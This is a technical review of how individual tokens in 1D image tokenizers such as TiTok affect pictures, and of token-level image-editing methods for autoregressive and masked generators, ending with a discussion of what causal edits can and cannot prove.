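Replacing a token in a grid mostly changes one region of the picture. Replacing one in a short 1D sequence can change the whole picture, for example by blurring the background or changing the light. The clearest cases of an image token controlling something people can name come from TiTok, which can represent a picture with only 32 tokens. In those cases, the meaning is tied more to the token's position in the sequence than to its code. Image-editing programs rarely use such meanings and instead select the tokens to change using masks, attention or probabilities.

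### How much of the picture one token affects

TiTok's decoder first predicts an ordinary tokenizer's grid, which that tokenizer's own decoder turns into pixels. Changing one of TiTok's 32 tokens can change the entire grid, because every patch placeholder in TiTok's decoder can draw on all 32.

But tokens in a 1D sequence don't always have such a wide effect. *Patch-Derived or Register Tokens?* (Schenkel, Schürmann and Taş, 2026) compares two tokenizers trained in the same way, each with up to 256 tokens and 16,384 codes. One makes its tokens from the image patches, and the other uses extra learned vectors, as TiTok does. The researchers replaced one token at a time with a random code and measured how much each pixel changed. Tokens made from patches mostly affected one area, although some of the earliest had a wider effect. Many of the 1D tokens also affected mainly one area, even though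 the design didn't assign them to one. Others had diffuse effects, and a substantial number hardly changed the picture.

To measure how widely a token's effect spreads, Schenkel and colleagues computed the share qⱼ of the total change that falls in each patch j, and then the entropy

H = −Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ.

H is 0 if all the change is in one patch and log 256, or about 5.5, if it is spread evenly over 256 patches. The 1D tokens generally scored higher, and aligning the tokenizer with DINOv2's features raised their scores further. But H ignores the size of the change, so a high score can also come from a token with a tiny effect everywhere. Schenkel and colleagues attribute a cluster of maximum scores in the aligned 1D tokenizer to such inactive tokens.

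Tokens can have local effects even when the sequence is short. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) describes a model with 32 tokens, most of which each affect one connected region. Token 26 is an exception, with an effect that extends across the image but falls mainly on the background.

Ordinary training lets the decoder ignore some tokens, a failure that *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls "token neglect". The paper's tokenizer, CompTok, is trained alongside a second network that recovers the tokens from the decoded picture, which penalises the decoder for ignoring any of them. Training also mixes tokens from two pictures and penalises unrealistic results. This gives each token a detectable effect, but not necessarily one that a person could name. CompTok's tokens are also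 continuous, so there are no discrete codes to interpret.

### Finding the position that controls an attribute

Lao Beyer and colleagues looked for attributes in the version of TiTok with 32 tokens and 4,096 codes. They used CLIP to sort ImageNet's validation pictures into classes described by text prompts, such as different lighting conditions. For each position k, they averaged the codebook vectors that occurred there in each class. If μ₁, μ₂ and so on are these averages, the position's importance is

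g(k) = ‖cov(μ₁, μ₂, …)‖,

which is large when the averages differ between classes. Suppose the average at position 5 is (1, 0) for bright pictures and (−1, 0) for dark ones, while position 9 has the same average for both. Position 5 then scores 2 and position 9 scores 0.

For several attributes, a few positions scored much higher than the rest. The plots use normalised scores, so they show which positions vary most with an attribute but not by how much. The score also measures only association. If most blurred backgrounds in ImageNet are in close-ups of birds, a position that records birds will also appear to record blur.

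The researchers therefore also changed the tokens, searching all 4,096 codes for the replacement that altered the pixels most. Many of these replacements gave valid pictures, and most changed an attribute that the first test had linked to the position. This agreement makes it less likely that the links come only from associations in ImageNet. But because the search picks the most extreme replacement, it shows what a position can change rather than what a typical replacement does there.

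No single position seems to encode the object's identity. Lao Beyer and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the ImageNet class from the code at one position, using a separate lookup table for each position. Accuracy was poor at every position, although it was higher at those with high importance scores.

Some positions are consistently more useful for recognising objects. In another test, the researchers started with all 32 tokens and repeatedly removed the position a classifier needed least. The last four left were positions 4, 11, 18 and 12. When the classifier read the encoder's continuous features instead, the most useful positions were 11, 12, 4 and 24, so three of the four were the same.

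Quantisation may help give token positions their separate roles. A version of TiTok with continuous tokens didn't show the same correspondence between positions and attributes. However, this compares two trained models, so the difference could have other causes.

### Copying a token from another picture

Once Lao Beyer and colleagues had found the token position for an attribute, they could edit a picture without any search. They encoded the picture and a reference picture with the desired attribute, replaced the picture's token at that position with the reference's, and decoded the result. For example, they could blur the background of a photograph by copying a token from an unrelated picture that they had blurred artificially.

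Background blur, lighting and sharpness transferred accurately to what the researchers call "essentially arbitrary target images". Pose and gaze transferred only in some cases. The researchers show one success and one failure for these properties, and report no success rate for any attribute. The difference may be because some positions record a picture's overall appearance, whereas a pose depends on which animal is in the picture and where it stands.

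These edits support "position 12 controls lighting" more than "code 800 means dark". All 32 positions share one codebook, so code 800 could mean dark at position 12 and something unrelated at position 20. A complete dictionary would need an entry for each combination of position and code, or 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries. Lao Beyer and colleagues always copied a token to the same position, so they didn't test whether a code keeps any of its meaning at other positions.

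### Changing all the tokens to match a text

For edits that no single position controls, such as turning one animal into another, the researchers let a program change all 32 tokens. The program adjusts the vectors ẑ₁ to ẑ₃₂ that go into the quantiser, and tries to maximise

CLIP(Dec(VQ(ẑ₁), …, VQ(ẑ₃₂)), text),

where VQ is the quantiser, Dec the decoder and CLIP the similarity between picture and text. As in training, the straight-through estimator supplies the gradient. An edit with 300 steps takes about seven seconds on one A100 processor.

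A program that maximises a CLIP score might raise it without making the picture match the prompt any better. The researchers therefore also scored the results with SigLIP, a similar network that played no part in the optimisation. They started from 2,000 pictures randomly paired with prompts. Changing pixels directly raised the CLIP score from 0.12 to 0.59 but the SigLIP score only from −16.2 to −14.4. Changing tokens raised the CLIP score less, to 0.36, but the SigLIP score much more, to −0.3. The token changes thus brought the pictures closer to the prompts by SigLIP's measure as well as CLIP's.

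The method works best with few tokens and with quantisation. The table gives the FID (lower is better) of 5,000 pictures made from a pool of 1,000 starting pictures.

| Tokenizer | FID |
|---|---|
| TiTok, 32 discrete tokens | 15.1 |
| The same tokenizer, without quantising during the search | 17.1 |
| TiTok, 128 discrete tokens | 22.3 |
| TiTok, 32 continuous tokens | 33.2 |
| VQGAN grid | 34.3 |

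With additional noise and a penalty on large vectors, the 32-token version reached an FID of 8.2 on 50,000 pictures without a trained prior. The same kind of search can also fill in missing parts of a picture or start from random vectors instead of a photograph. Lao Beyer and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer itself can act as a generator.

We can learn little about any one token from this success, because CLIP scores only the finished picture. Suppose the search turns a dog into a cat by changing 20 tokens. Some of the changes may produce the cat, others may correct side effects, and a few may do nothing. Restoring the original tokens one at a time would help separate these roles, but Lao Beyer and colleagues don't report doing so.

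*Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* reports that searching for better codes improved TiTok's reconstructions without any change to the decoder. For a version with 128 tokens, the signal-to-noise ratio rose by 1.9 decibels. The codes the encoder chooses, which any dictionary would have to explain, are therefore not the best ones for rebuilding the picture.

### How full generators edit pictures

Editing becomes harder when a prior also generates tokens, because one change can affect those that follow. In *Anchor Token Matching*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) disturbed tokens at different stages of generation in a model that produces them one by one. Disturbing the first 20% changed a structural similarity score by 0.56, compared with 0.08 for the last 20%. They conclude that early tokens set the global structure and late ones only the fine detail. But part of the gap comes from the test's design,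 because the first 80% of tokens are already fixed when the last 20% change, and in a generator that works row by row they cover most of the picture.

To limit this drift, Hu and colleagues draw several candidates for each token from the prior's prediction for the new prompt, and keep the one whose codebook vector is closest to the original token's. If none is close enough, they sample from the prior without this constraint. The method requires a measure of similarity between codes but no information about what the codes represent.

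Masked generators make it easier to leave part of a picture alone, because they can keep any set of tokens and predict the rest. *EditMGT* (Chow, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the generator's attention to score how strongly each image token relates to the instruction, and restores the original token wherever the score is below a threshold. If the threshold is high enough, the whole picture stays the same. On a standard set of edits, EditMGT's average pixel difference was 0.093, compared with 0.069 for the best competing system, but it had the highest CLIP similarity. Both measures cover the whole picture, so they don't separate damage to the background from the intended change.

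*GIDE* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a segmentation model to outline the object that a user has described, clicked on or put in a box. It regenerates only the tokens inside the outline. To keep some of the object's structure, it first records how far the generator's predictions are from the original tokens, then adds part of that difference to the predictions for the new prompt.

Generators that work from coarse grids to fine ones offer another way to preserve a picture. The simplest method keeps the original coarse tokens and generates the finer ones from the new prompt. *Discrete Noise Inversion for Next-scale Autoregressive Text-based Image Editing* (2025) calls this "Regeneration". El-Ghoussani, Hölle and colleagues (2026) found that it can still change the whole picture, as they report in *Prompt-Guided Image Editing with Masked Logit Nudging in Visual Autoregressive Models*.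 Newer methods therefore also choose which places in the finer grids to change.

*Training-Free Text-Guided Image Editing with Visual Autoregressive Model* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces AREdit, an editing method for Infinity, which represents each code as a string of bits and predicts every bit separately. AREdit compares each original bit's probability under the old and new prompts. If a bit has a probability of 0.9 with "cat" in the prompt and 0.3 with "dog", AREdit marks it for resampling because its probability fell by 0.6. It keeps bits that are equally likely under both prompts.

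El-Ghoussani and colleagues run the generator with both prompts and select the places where attention to the words differs most, for example the top 20%. Elsewhere, they pull the predictions strongly towards the original tokens. The table compares their method with AREdit and VARIN, which was introduced in *Discrete Noise Inversion*, on PIE-Bench, a benchmark of 700 edits. VARIN reconstructs the random choices that would have produced the original picture and reuses them with the new prompt.

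| Method | Generator | Signal-to-noise ratio outside the edit | CLIP match inside the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AREdit | Infinity | 24.2 dB | 22.7 |
| VARIN | HART | 26.5 dB | 21.3 |
| El-Ghoussani and colleagues | Infinity | 27.9 dB | 22.0 |
| El-Ghoussani and colleagues | SWITTI | 29.7 dB | 22.7 |

On Infinity, the attention mask preserves the background better than AREdit does, but the edited area matches the prompt less well. Scores are higher on SWITTI, so the results also depend on the generator. El-Ghoussani and colleagues add a step that corrects reconstruction errors outside the edited area, so the mask may not be the only reason the background is preserved.

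Other methods for these generators also work without named codes. *Rethinking Structure Preservation in Text-Guided Image Editing with Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) refines its mask from coarse to fine and reuses some of the generator's internal features to preserve structure. Fang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Model the Edit, Not the Image*, use no mask and compute a new probability for each of Infinity's bits:

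new = original + (with new prompt − with old prompt).

The EditMod method treats an original bit of +1 as having a probability of 0.99. If the generator gives +1 a probability of 0.8 under the old prompt and 0.1 under the new one, the new probability of +1 after the adjustment is 0.29, so the bit will probably flip.

Fang and colleagues preserve the picture best when they keep the first three of Infinity's 13 scales, apply this rule to the next five and regenerate the last five. Keeping the first three reduced a measure of perceptual difference from 0.357 to 0.221. The last five scales contain most of the tokens, so EditMod can replace much of a picture's code while keeping the picture recognisable. Many differences between the old and new tokens would therefore be unrelated to the requested edit.

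The strictest guarantee comes from a mask that a person or another program supplies. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Edit the Bits, Diff the Codes*, combine the vectors c of the original and newly generated codes at each place:

c_edit = c_old + αG(c_new − c_old).

G is 0 outside the mask and rises to 1 inside it, and α sets the strength of the edit. The decoder therefore receives the original vectors outside the mask, but pixels near the edge can still change because the decoder combines neighbouring positions. At the soft edge of the mask, G lies between 0 and 1, so the combined vector may not match any code, and the edit can't always be written as a list of replaced tokens.

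### What an edit proves

Editing a token shows its effect only in the pictures that were edited. If a token from a blurred photograph blurs the background in 30 other photographs, it causes blur in those 30, but it doesn't follow that the encoder uses the same token for every blurred background, or that the token would blur a picture unlike the ones tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise says that experiments that swap a network's internal states establish causal relevance only for the kind of data tested. The same limit applies to CORTEX's edits of birds' heads and to the transfers of latent actions between videos.

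Edits can also put a network into a state that it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this is common across a wide range of intervention methods. These states can be harmless, but they can also activate hidden pathways that make a wrong explanation look right. As with CORTEX's search, every replacement token is a real code, but the combination may be one that no photograph produces. The search through all 4,096 codes is especially likely to produce such combinations because it selects for extreme results. Copying a token from a real picture is safer because the encoder chose that code for that position.

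Even a successful edit may not explain what the unedited model does. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that an intervention establishes the effect of the manipulation but doesn't by itself confirm an interpretation of the original computation. For example, a code might darken every picture it is copied into, even though the encoder uses it mainly for night scenes and records the darkness of indoor pictures with other tokens. Failed edits are also ambiguous because other tokens may carry the same information, as with Mimi.

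To test whether a code has a stable meaning, researchers would have to state the claim in advance, for example that code 800 at position 12 darkens a picture. They would insert the code at that position in hundreds of new pictures and ask people who don't know the claim to describe what changed. They would also try random codes at position 12 and code 800 at other positions. If code 800 darkened 90% of the pictures at position 12 and random codes there darkened 40%, the code would have its own meaning at that position. If it didn't darken pictures at other positions, the meaning would belong to the combination of code and position. Lao Beyer and colleagues' examples suggest that some combinations for lighting and blur would pass, but nobody seems to have published such a test.
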